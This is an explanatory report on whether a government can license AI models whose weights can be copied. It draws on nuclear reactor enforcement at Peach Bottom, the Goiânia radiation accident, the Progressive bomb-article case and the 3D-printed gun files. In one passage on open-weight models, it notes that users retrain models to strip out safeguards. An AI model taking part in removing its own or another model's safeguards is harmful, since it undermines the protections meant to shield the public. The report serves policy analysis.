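# Licensing AI Models Whose Weights Can Be Copied: What a Regulator Can and Cannot Withdraw

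## Reactor licenses, model weights and what an AI license could attach to

AI licensing would require companies to get a government's permission before they train, sell or publish certain AI models. Governments already license air travel, banking, drug manufacture and power generation, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and detailed case for licensing AI, cites those industries as precedents. The paper is about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. Laws identify them by the computing power used to train them, their cost or their developer's revenue. The paper would reserve licenses for the riskiest activities, where weaker rules look inadequate. It also quotes Jason Matheny, chief executive of the US research organization RAND, who wanted a regime under which tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared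 around the world". Such sharing is the main difficulty for licensing, because a trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it. A regulator enforces a license largely by threatening to take it away, and the threat works best when the licensed thing stays where the regulator can find it.

### Licenses and fixed plants

A license here means a government permission, with conditions, without which an activity is unlawful. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which sets the procedures of US federal agencies, defines the term broadly to include a permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter or "other form of permission". It defines licensing to include suspending and revoking a license as well as granting one.

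Many AI developers publish a "license" with their models, but these are private conditions on use and are better called "terms of use." *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found custom terms with acceptable-use rules on 17.8% of the models it examined. The legal footing of such terms is uncertain. Courts accept that copyright covers source code, but no settled precedent extends it to model weights, and according to the paper, such protection is unlikely because copyright requires a human author. Compliance is uncertain too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions an allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although Meta's terms explicitly forbade it.

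Reactor licenses are among the most enforceable government licenses. *License required; limited work authorization*, a rule in the eCFR (the US government's online text of federal regulations), bars anyone in the United States from possessing or using a reactor except as a license authorizes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Subsequent Renewed Facility Operating License* for Unit 2 of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania allowed one company, Exelon Generation (now Constellation Energy Generation), to operate one boiling water reactor "at the designated location" at no more than 4,016 megawatts of heat. The license is subject to every commission order "now or hereafter in effect". This makes it a continuing license, which lasts only while the holder meets its conditions and which the regulator can suspend at any time. The commission also required a decommissioning trust fund, which had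 to hold at least $71,250,231 when the unit passed to Exelon Generation.

The NRC also keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant, who visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks and watch repairs. Nilsen (2026) reported in CNN's *Trump has undermined the agency* that the commission was proposing to cut its annual inspection hours by 40%, though officials said the cut would spare the resident inspectors. So a regulator that wants to stop a reactor has to deal with only one site, one operator and one machine, and its own staff there can see whether the operator has obeyed.

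*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments can control nuclear technology because a chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few people can get, and that AI has no equivalent input. Advanced chips come closest, and smugglers have reportedly moved them to China on a large scale. The commentary criticizes the treaty system against the spread of weapons, not the licensing of power stations, and one of the alternatives it prefers is the US Food and Drug Administration, itself a licensing agency. Its point about scarcity still applies to licensing, because a reactor's operator depends on a material that the state can count and withhold, while the holder of a copied model does not.

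### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that are set during training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, uses the term for all the learnable parameters derived by training on massive datasets. A program repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs, and they stay fixed once training ends. A person with the weights and a small amount of code can then run the model without the training data or the engineers who built it.

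Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. They fit on a one-terabyte drive of the kind sold for home computers. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) also gives 810 gigabytes as the minimum memory needed to load the model in its original precision. Rounding each weight to one byte halves the size but may reduce quality. The rounded version is a simple example of a derivative model, which is a model made from another model's weights by compression, further training or merging.

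A copy of a weights file is identical to the original, and its numbers don't depend on which computer holds them, so it works just as well. Someone who steals a reactor's drawings still has to build the reactor and find fuel, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. That is why RAND writes that an attacker who took the weights would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

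Weights are convenient for a regulator in one respect, because a developer can keep them on a few secured servers. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast weights with the know-how behind AI, which is scattered over code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. Weights are a discrete object, so a license can specify what the developer must guard.

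Someone who has the file may also be unable to run it. According to Solaiman and colleagues, even the halved version of Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which at about $25,000 each come to $200,000 before the cost of servers. Few individuals will spend that. But the price of hardware is less of a barrier than it seems, because anyone with an account and enough money can rent the machines from a cloud company, and developers also release much smaller models trained to imitate big ones. Some of these smaller models, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can run on a personal computer.

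### Who can switch a model off

Weights can leave a developer's control through publication, leak or theft. A developer that publishes weights lets anyone download them, usually from a repository such as Hugging Face, where Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025. A leak starts when an authorized recipient, such as a researcher who received the weights under an agreement, passes them on. A thief takes them without permission, perhaps by breaking into the developer's network or using an insider's access.

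A regulator can forbid a licensed company to publish its weights and, as *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests, make protection against theft a condition of the license. It can revoke nothing from a leaker or thief who never held a license, and must rely on prosecuting them, if it can find them. The copies are equally usable whether the weights were published, leaked or stolen. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024), a catalogue written to support standards for general-purpose AI, lists public release and security breach under a single heading. In both cases the model "cannot be decommissioned" because the developer no longer controls it, whereas Peach Bottom's owners had to set aside money for decommissioning.

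A hosted model's weights stay on computers run by or for its developer, and users send it requests over a network without ever handling the weights. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse a customer or stop the service for everybody. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, and each person who runs it can switch off only their own copy.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), open-weight models spread quickly and irreversibly, nobody can monitor them centrally, and users can retrain them to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities. People have already tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that released weights "cannot be recalled", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls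 the spread of risks after a release international and irreversible. These problems arise because a download gives the recipient a complete copy that has no connection to the developer.

A model can be both hosted and open-weight. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its v3 model and also sells access to v3 on its own service, and any cloud company with enough hardware can offer the same model from the published file. An order closing DeepSeek's service would not close the others. But each of those companies could cut off its own customers, so a regulator could still limit the use of an open-weight model after its release, at least as long as most people prefer renting a model to running one themselves.

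### Developer, model, deployment

A reactor license covers a company, a machine and an activity at one address, so cancelling it affects all three. With AI, the company, the model and the activity can be separated, so a legislature has to decide which one it is licensing. *Frontier AI Regulation* distinguishes licenses for developing a model from licenses for deploying it, and adds in a footnote that in either case the state could license the activity or the entity. A state could also license the model itself, so an AI license could attach to the developer, the model or the deployment.

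A developer license would permit a company to train frontier models. The conditions in *Frontier AI Regulation* include security measures against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. Revocation would legally oblige the company to stop training and, if the license also covered holding and running models, to shut down its existing models. It would not bind people who had already obtained the weights, since they were never licensees.

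A model license would permit one particular set of weights, much as aviation authorities certify a type of aircraft. Revoking the license would make it illegal for anyone in the regulator's jurisdiction to supply that model or, under a stricter statute, to run it. The regulator would then have to define how much further training turns the banned model into a different one, because derivative models would appear immediately.

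A deployment license would permit a company to offer a particular model to particular users in a particular way. *Frontier AI Regulation* compares this to drug regulation, which lets companies sell only drugs that have been properly tested. Revoking the license would end that service, but the company could still keep the weights and use them internally. Other companies offering the same model would continue until the regulator revoked their licenses or, if they had none, prosecuted them.

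The 2023 paper argues that deployment licenses alone may not be enough for models that could do large-scale harm. Thieves may steal a model before its launch, and developers use models in-house and test them on small groups well before selling them widely. Both are good reasons to add a developer license, but they apply only before the weights get out. Once many strangers hold a model, only a license attached to the model itself covers them. It does so by making each of them a lawbreaker, whom the regulator would then have to identify.

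### Revocation, withdrawal and recall

In reports about AI models, "pulled" can mean three different things. Revocation means that a regulator cancels a license. Withdrawal means that the provider or distributors stop supplying the model. In US administrative law, a license can also be withdrawn, but here the word applies only to models. Recall means getting back, deleting or disabling copies that others already hold.

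Suppose a company serves its newest model to customers over a network, has lent that model's weights to ten university laboratories, and last year published the weights of an older version. The regulator then revokes the company's license. At first, this changes only what the company may lawfully do, and every copy still works. If the company obeys, it shuts down its servers, and its customers lose the newest model.

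Withdrawal goes a little further. The company stops sending copies to laboratories, deletes the download page for the older version and asks Hugging Face to remove duplicates. It could have chosen to do all this without a regulator. The older version is now harder to get for people who never had it, but the ten laboratories still have the newest model. Everyone who downloaded the older one still has it and can upload it elsewhere.

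Recalling the weights from the laboratories is at least conceivable, because the company knows their names and has agreements with them. It can demand that they delete the files and confirm it in writing. The confirmation is hard to check, because a forgotten backup or a copy on a student's drive leaves no trace at the company. The regulator may also have no authority over a laboratory abroad. A register of holders would help. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government and submit to inspection, and the government keeps a database of them. *Frontier AI Regulation* offers the program as a precedent for licensing at the development stage. With a similar rule for weights, the regulator could send an inspector to each of the ten laboratories without relying on the company's records.

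The company may know how many times the older version was downloaded, but it has no list of who now holds copies, and those people have little reason to cooperate with a recall. Car owners want faulty brakes recalled because the fault endangers them, whereas a banned model usually still works well for whoever holds it. Whatever the statute called it, any approval to publish that version would in effect have been a one-time release permission, with no power over the copies afterward.

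To judge what a shutdown order achieved, we need to know what it attached to, who held copies when it arrived, and what was still running afterwards. A reactor shutdown order attaches to an operator and its unit, nobody else has a copy, and nothing runs afterwards. If the regulator in the example had revoked a deployment license, the order would have attached to one service. The company, ten laboratories and an unknown number of strangers would still have held copies, and any of them could still have been running the model outside that service. For open-weight models, what is still running is the hardest of these facts to establish because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out, their real-world spread and use are difficult to track. A download count records how often people fetched a file from one site, but not how many copies they passed on by other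 means or how many of the downloaded copies anyone ever ran.

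## Peach Bottom, 1987: a reactor ordered shut

In 1987 the Philadelphia Electric Company ran two boiling water reactors, Units 2 and 3, at the Peach Bottom plant on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had licensed them in 1973 and 1974. On March 24 the NRC's regional office received information that operators were sleeping in the control room. On March 31 the agency ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 had stopped for refueling on March 15, and the order required the company to keep it cold.

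The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), a circular to all reactor licensees, reports that control room staff had periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly on the shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. It also reports that their managers either knew and condoned it or should have known. The NRC staff paper *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* adds that operators had at times left the control room area unattended or played video games.

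The NRC had seen warnings before it ordered the shutdown. In June 1985 one of its inspectors found a reactor operator apparently asleep, and a year later it proposed a fine for a series of operator errors. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* lists eight notices of violation and $485,000 in penalties between 1970 and 1987. The fines had not stopped operators from sleeping on the night shift. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency issued the order, without waiting for an accident, because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely.

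### What the company had to change

According to the NRC's *Modification of Requirements of Order* (1989), the order required the company to keep both reactors in cold shutdown, explain how it would follow the rules during the shutdown, and produce a comprehensive plan for safe operation before it proposed to run either one.

The company submitted its first plan on August 7, 1987. The NRC twice asked for more information, then postponed further review on October 8 because the plan did not address the company's inability to find and fix its own problems. The company split its nuclear business from its fossil-fuel and hydroelectric plants, put it under an executive with no other duties, stationed a vice president at Peach Bottom and gave its quality inspectors a wider role. The chairman and the president both retired in March 1988. The operators went through retraining, and the NRC accepted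 a revised plan on October 19, 1988.

By then the NRC had also acted against individuals, because reactor operators hold personal licenses separate from the plant's. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that, besides the proposed fine on the company, 33 present or former operators faced fines of $500 to $1,000, the first the agency had imposed on individual operators. The NRC also considered revoking the operators' licenses but decided against it, partly because the retraining seemed to have worked, and partly because managers bore much of the blame and the plant needed people who knew the plant. The shift superintendents' licenses had already ended when the company took them off licensed duties.

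The NRC did not rely on the written plan alone. Its staff tested the six operating crews on a simulator, and one crew and a supervisor from another failed and had to retrain. The NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1989) records three resident inspectors and 8,154 hours of inspection in the eleven months to June 1989. Inspectors watched the control room around the clock for parts of that time.

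### When the reactors came back

*Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1989) records that the commissioners voted 3–0 on April 17, 1989, to let the staff authorize a restart. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* described this as a vote to lift the order, but the order stayed in force for more than five months afterward. On April 26 the NRC's regional administrator changed one section of the order so that Unit 2 could run at up to 35% of full power.

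Unit 2's operators started a chain reaction the next day. The unit returned to service on May 22, after an outage that Philadelphia Electric Company's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Unit 2 Startup Report* (1989) puts at 774 days, including refueling and maintenance. The NRC raised the limit to 70% on June 28 and to full power on July 21, and the unit reached full power on August 4. The agency ended the order on October 5, 1989. Unit 2 tripped that day when a steam valve closed during a test, and the NRC traced the trip to an equipment fault.

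Unit 3 took longer because the company had used the shutdown to replace its recirculation pipes. An NRC team inspected the unit from November 13 to 17, 1989, and concluded that staff and equipment were ready or that the company had a sound process for finishing what remained (Blough, 1990, *Combined Inspection 50-277/89-82; 50-278/89-82*). Restart began on November 19. The reactor went critical, meaning it sustained a chain reaction, on November 20 and reached full power on January 5, 1990 (NRC, 1990, *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance*).

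So the NRC could restore permission to operate in stages and withdraw it again at any stage. It had a lot of discretion, and the GAO found that it had no criteria for what it or a utility should do after a shutdown. Sleeping on duty does not always lead to a shutdown. When security guards at Peach Bottom were found napping two decades later, the NRC left both reactors running and issued a low-level finding in February 2008. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* criticizes this leniency but notes that the operators in 1987 had slept as a deliberate practice that management tolerated.

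### From suspension to termination

The 1987 order suspended power operation but did not revoke the plant's licenses. The NRC could have gone further under Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the statute that governs reactor licensing. That section lets the agency revoke a license for a material false statement in the application, for failure to build or run the plant as the license requires, or for breaking the Act or the agency's rules. The agency may also revoke a license over conditions that would have justified refusing it originally, however it learns of them. A company must therefore keep qualifying for its license after receiving it.

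Section 186 also requires the NRC to follow the Administrative Procedure Act. Under the Act, an agency must normally give the license holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings. It may skip both if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

A rule in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 2.202, turns these powers into a procedure for modifying, suspending or revoking a license:

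1. The NRC serves an order that sets out the violations or hazards, the action it proposes and the date on which the action takes effect.
2. The holder answers in writing and may demand a hearing.
3. If safety requires it or the violation was willful, the NRC may make the order effective immediately, so that the hearing comes afterward.
4. The holder may ask for a stay of that immediate effect, on the ground that the order rests on suspicion or error and lacks adequate evidence.

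The Peach Bottom order took effect as soon as the NRC issued it, so any argument about its merits would have taken place with the reactors already off. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) gives its full title as "Order Suspending Power Operation and Order to Show Cause." The commissioners later approved a revision of the procedure. According to Chilk in *SECY-89-321*, the revision separates orders that can affect a license from demands for information, which need not carry a right to a hearing. The NRC can also use the same power on many plants at once. In a 2002 order (Federal Register, 2002), it cited section 186 and 10 CFR 2.202 and modified every license on an attached list, effective immediately.

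Under section 186, once the NRC has revoked a license, it may immediately retake the holder's special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium). In cases of extreme importance to national security or public health, it may seize the material, or enter the plant and operate it, before giving the usual notice. Under section 188, if the public needs the electricity, the NRC may order that a plant whose license it has revoked be taken over and run for a time, with just compensation to the owner.

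Under Section 184, a company cannot escape these powers through a sale, because nobody may transfer a license, directly or by selling control of the company that holds it, unless the NRC has the full facts and consents in writing. The NRC can set terms when it consents. For example, Peach Bottom's owners had to have decommissioning money in place when Unit 2 passed to Exelon Generation.

An owner can't end its duties by closing the plant either. Under 10 CFR 50.82, a company that decides to shut down a power reactor permanently must certify this to the NRC within 30 days, and certify again once it has permanently removed the fuel from the reactor vessel. The license then no longer permits operation, but it still binds the owner. The owner has 60 years to decommission the plant and must submit a plan for terminating the license at least two years before the intended termination date. The NRC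 terminates the license only when the owner has finished dismantling the plant according to the plan and a final radiation survey shows that the site is fit for release.

Peach Bottom's own Unit 1, a small early reactor that stopped in 1974, shows how long a license can outlast a reactor's operation. The NRC's *Notice of Opportunity for Prior Hearing* (1987) concerned a proposal to extend the unit's possession-only license to December 24, 2015. The same amendment would have removed the company's authority to hold special nuclear material there, leaving it a licensee with no fuel and no reactor to run.

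This explains why a regulator may prefer suspension to revocation. A company with a suspended license can't earn money from its reactor but must still carry out every duty the license imposes. If the NRC had revoked the Peach Bottom licenses in 1987, it would have had to decide at once who was responsible for two radioactive buildings and their fuel.

### Why the order worked

These powers depend on physical facts about reactors, starting with the fixed site and its resident inspectors. But inspectors with access to the building still missed much of what happened there at night. Staff had slept on duty for at least five months before the agency received information about it on March 24.

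The reactors' output was visible too. A large reactor feeds a grid that other companies and public bodies measure, and when it stops, someone has to buy replacement power. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission put the cost of that power for April 1987 at $5,852,425, which it later revised to $5,589,952. It also ordered the company to log the hourly cost of its last 900 megawatts of supply. Secret operation of Unit 3 would have shown up in those records. The company also had a strong financial reason to satisfy the NRC. By its own account, the shutdown cost it $58 million in 1987, and it had promised not to charge customers for power it bought solely because of the order.

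A reactor's fuel can be counted. During the outage, the Philadelphia Electric Company replaced 272 fuel bundles in Unit 2 with 272 new ones, which its report lists by type. It finished loading on July 1, 1987, and had checked the position and orientation of the bundles by the next day. Unit 3 had no fuel for much of the shutdown, so it could not have run then even without the order. An NRC inspection report (1989) dates its reloading to September 10 through 20. NRC rules also require a reactor's owner to physically inventory its special nuclear material at least once every 12 months, so the agency would know what to collect if it used its power to take the material back.

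Finally, the owner must keep staff at a reactor after it shuts down, because the used fuel continues to produce heat and the plant stays radioactive for decades. The NRC can attach its continuing conditions to this work, which the owner has to do anyway.

Like a reactor, a hosted AI model has a known address, and its owner can shut off access, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 under a US export-control order in June 2026. But a data center's electricity use doesn't show which model is running. The Atomic Energy Act's controls on nuclear design information, which led to a court case against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979, have none of these physical aids to enforcement.

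### Goiânia and lost radioactive sources

Nuclear regulators also license things that can be moved. Hospitals, factories and oil companies use radioactive sources, which are small, usually sealed amounts of radioactive material, to treat cancer, inspect welds or survey wells. Some fit in a hand, and a license for any source depends on the holder keeping track of it.

The worst known failure happened in Goiânia, Brazil, while the Peach Bottom reactors were shut down. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Radiological Accident in Goiânia* (1988) reports that a private radiotherapy clinic moved to new premises around the end of 1985 and left behind a treatment machine containing cesium-137. The clinic did not notify the licensing authority, as its license required. Workers later demolished part of the old building, leaving the machine in an open ruin.

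On September 13, 1987, two people looking for scrap metal removed the source assembly, took it home and broke open the capsule. They sold the pieces to a junkyard. Its owner noticed that the material inside glowed blue in the dark, and over the following days he gave grains of it to friends and relatives, some of whom rubbed it on their skin. His wife connected the powder with the illness around her and took the remains by bus to a public health office on September 28. A physicist identified the radiation the next day, 16 days after the theft.

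Four people died, including a six-year-old girl, and 28 suffered radiation burns. The authorities monitored about 112,000 people and found contamination on or in 249.

The Brazilian authority had a licensee, an address and a rule that covered the situation exactly. For nearly two years the machine stayed at the licensed address, so a single visit to the old clinic would probably have prevented the accident. The license became ineffective when the clinic abandoned the machine and nobody checked. After September 13 an inspector would have found only an empty machine, and the people who had the cesium had never applied for a license or heard of one.

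Regulators have since tried to track radioactive sources more closely. In the United States, the NRC's National Source Tracking System covers the more dangerous ones. Licensees must report when they make, ship, receive or dispose of a source, so if one disappears, the agency at least knows what is missing and who was last recorded as holding it.

A tracking system of this kind can work because a radioactive source is a single object. When the junkyard owner gave a neighbor some of the powder, he had less of it himself. The capsule had held cesium with an activity of 50.9 terabecquerels, and investigators could compare that total with the roughly 44 terabecquerels they accounted for in the contamination. They could also detect the cesium at a distance, and they surveyed the city by helicopter and by car. Someone who passes on a file of model weights keeps the whole file, so there is no original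 quantity against which to check what an investigator has recovered. A drive holding the weights also gives off no signal that a detector could pick up from a distance. The Goiânia source came to light because it made people ill, which a file of weights does not do.

A radioactive source also decays. Cesium-137 loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years, so by 2026 the Goiânia cesium had roughly two-fifths of its strength left, and after three centuries it will have about a thousandth. Every copy of a model's weights, by contrast, can still do what it could on the day someone made it. Newer models may make an old one less attractive, but cheaper computers let more people run it.

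## The Progressive case and the 3D-printed gun files: designs already published

The Atomic Energy Act controls nuclear information as well as reactors and fuel. The US government has tried at least twice to stop the spread of a dangerous design that anyone could copy, first a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979 and then, from 2013, computer files for printing a gun.

### Secret from creation

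The Act calls protected nuclear information Restricted Data. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren quotes the definition, which covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Data stays in this category unless the government declassifies or removes it. The Act forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage, and it lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

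An official has to decide to classify most secrets, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, so lawyers call it "born secret". According to Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, the rule applies equally to a government laboratory, a private company and a Princeton undergraduate working alone. The undergraduate was John Aristotle Phillips, who designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources in 1976, and the government classified his work.

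### The injunction against The Progressive

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and wrote an article for The Progressive, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. On February 27, 1979, the managing editor sent the manuscript to the department and asked it to check the technical details. Department officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8. Judge Warren barred publication the next day, and on March 26 he issued a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last until the court decided the case.

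US courts call an order against publishing something a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. Warren believed his order was the first of its kind against a publication. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country skip dead ends in developing a hydrogen bomb, which only five countries then had. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people.

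He also compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe its rights, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly letting it publish might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could correct. The Supreme Court had refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute forbade their publication.

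The magazine's main defense was that the information was already public. Warren accepted that some of it was, but he found that no public source described the American design correctly and that Morland had needed expertise to select and combine the relevant facts. The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government on this point in an affidavit.

The defendants presented better evidence in June. The government had declassified two weapons reports by mistake, and for several years any visitor to the Los Alamos Scientific Library could read them. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three ideas that the government called the essential secret. Newspapers and magazines had also printed articles that touched on those ideas. Warren kept the injunction in place in his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), dated June 15. He held that a clerical error did not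 put the reports in the public domain and that the press articles were too speculative to count. He admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read the reports.

The injunction bound the magazine, its editors and Morland, but not anyone else who worked out or found the same information. Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc* reports that the government abandoned the case after other newspapers published the secret. The Progressive ran the article in November 1979.

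The magazine had also asked the government whether Morland was right, and the government suggested that he was by suing and telling a court that his article contained vital secrets. A suit over an AI model would have the same drawback, since officials would have to show that the model's answers were accurate enough to be dangerous.

The case settled little law. One trial judge, relying on affidavits before any trial, found that the Act covers publishing in a magazine and that the government would probably win. He added that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the Act. He expected the Supreme Court to review the case, but the government dropped it, so no higher court ruled on his reasoning. It remains open whether Congress may make secret what a private citizen works out from public sources.

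### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas organization that promotes homemade firearms, began posting gun designs online in 2012. The best known was for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. On May 8, 2013, the State Department asked the group to take the files down. The Arms Export Control Act and its regulations require approval to export technical data about listed weapons, and the department maintained that posting a file where foreigners can download it is an export. *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (Davis, 2016), an opinion for the federal appeals court that covers Texas, gives the legal history. According to Edith Jones, who dissented, the department had never enforced the rules against an internet posting in nearly forty years.

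By then many people had the files. Small Arms Defense Journal's *Defense Distributed* reports the group's claim that users downloaded them "hundreds of thousands of times" within days. Nobody has independently confirmed the number, and it counts downloads, not people. The group complied with the request, but other sites, such as The Pirate Bay, went on sharing the files. In the terms this report uses for AI models, the department got one distributor to withdraw the files but did not achieve a recall.

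The group then asked which files needed approval. The department answered only after Defense Distributed sued, nearly two years later, and decided that most of them did. The group argued in court that the approval rule was a prior restraint, and it asked for a preliminary injunction that would let it publish while the case went on. The appeals court refused by two votes to one. Davis reasoned much as Warren had: wrongly refusing the order would deprive the group of its rights for a time, but wrongly granting it would leave any new files online "essentially forever". The survival of the Liberator files on foreign sites supported this point. The case was still not futile, because the group planned to post more designs, which the government could keep offline. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech or whether posting them was an export.

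The State Department settled with Defense Distributed in 2018, and the dispute moved to the states. That July, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue if the group published its files for the state's residents. The group kept the files off its website and for several months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who was not registered or licensed as a manufacturer.

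Defense Distributed has offered the files on its website again since 2020. According to *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), it now screens visitors and sends the files over encrypted connections. It turns away people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms license. These checks apply only to files the group supplies, and the lawsuits have not affected the copies on other sites.

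On February 12, 2026, a unanimous appeals court upheld the dismissal of the group's challenge to the New Jersey law. Krause, who wrote the opinion, held that the First Amendment's free speech guarantee can cover computer code but does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. She did not rule that gun files are unprotected, but found that Defense Distributed had not explained what its files communicated and to whom. The group had turned down a chance to amend its complaint.

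The group has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts disagree about when code counts as speech (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, 2026, and the docket lists no decision yet on whether the justices will hear the case (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

### Acting before and after publication

The government saw Morland's article before publication in 1979 only because the magazine had sent it a copy. At that point the people with copies were the writer, the staff of a small magazine and the officials reviewing the manuscript, so a judge could address an order to those who meant to publish it. When officials acted on the Liberator files in 2013, press coverage had already led people to download them, and the government did not know who had copies.

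The legal grounds also differed. The Atomic Energy Act forbids harmful disclosure to anyone, while export law restricts only disclosure to foreigners. Davis noted that Defense Distributed could lawfully have shared its files online if it had limited them to US citizens. An export rule therefore gives a regulator no general power over copies held by Americans. Such a rule worked better against Claude Fable 5 because that model was hosted.

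The government kept neither design secret, though for different reasons. In 1979 other people published similar information without Morland's manuscript, while in 2013 people shared exact copies of the gun files. Both can happen with AI. Copies of published weights can outlast takedowns, as LLaMA's did, and even if one company keeps its weights secret, a rival may train a model with the same abilities. Training such a model costs far more than printing an article, so weights could stay secret longer than the bomb design did, as long as no copy gets out.

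### Could weights be Restricted Data?

A model trained on public documents might learn to combine them into a correct account of how to build a nuclear weapon. Zhang and Henderson argue that such an account may well be Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, even though no secret document was in the training data. If users can extract the information from published weights, the weights, or perhaps only those that encode it, may have been "born secret" during training. The developer of a hosted model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

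If this is right, the United States can already block some releases without passing an AI licensing law. The attorney general can seek an injunction against anyone who is about to break the Act. The requirement that a discloser have "reason to believe" the harm will occur might not protect a developer, because Warren in effect inferred that belief from the danger of the information. Several AI companies have also warned publicly that their models might help people build such weapons, and a prosecutor could quote those warnings.

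But much of this rests on Warren's preliminary ruling, which binds no other court. A court that required proof of what the developer actually believed might reach a different result. The argument also depends on classifying a model's weights as nuclear data because a user can make a program produce nuclear data from them. That is plausible when a simple question is enough, but weaker when the user must retrain the model first or already know most of the answer to get the rest. There is also no settled method for finding which of a model's billions of weights hold a particular fact, so an order against "those weights" would in practice apply to the whole model.

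The definition is also narrow, covering only nuclear weapons, nuclear material and nuclear energy, so it would not apply to a model that helps people make a pathogen or break into computer networks. A regulator could not use it as the basis for a general licensing system for dangerous models. Zhang and Henderson think the Act could override state laws on nuclear risks from AI, so it might even obstruct such a system.

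They propose that the government set clear thresholds and test models before release, because afterwards "you can't take it back". They also doubt that secrecy is the right tool if an ordinary person can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments might do better to concentrate on later steps, such as getting plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb.

### Whether weights are speech

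A rule requiring a license before anyone publishes weights could be a prior restraint if weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they generally are not, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights serve mainly as instructions for a machine.

Mark and Scher (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Governing AI R&D*, which favors government approval before release. They rely partly on Bernstein, a 1990s case about publishing encryption software, and read the appeals court as having ruled that object code, the version a computer runs, is not expressive. This overstates the ruling, since Krause points out that the court expressed no opinion on whether object code could be speech, and it later withdrew its decision. In 2001 another appeals court, in a case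 about software for unlocking DVDs, treated both source and object code as potentially protected when programmers use them to communicate.

An article in Lawfare takes the opposite side, arguing that language models have a claim to be pure speech because of what they consist of and how developers make them. It says laws restricting them should therefore have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test a US law can face. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, is impatient with the older slogan that code is speech. He thinks the better argument is that the technology is a large language model, which "should count for quite a bit".

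TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) is about model output, not weights. It warns that if the law did not treat the output as expression, the government could dictate what a model may and must say. That objection also applies to a hosted model whose license lists subjects it may not discuss. It is much weaker against a license that requires a developer to protect its weights from theft, because a developer that wants to keep its weights private loses no chance to speak.

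Even if weights are speech, a licensing law could survive. In the DVD case, the court applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test, and upheld the law because it targeted what the software did and not the ideas it conveyed. A legislature could defend a rule on weights in the same way if the rule targeted dangerous abilities and not opinions.

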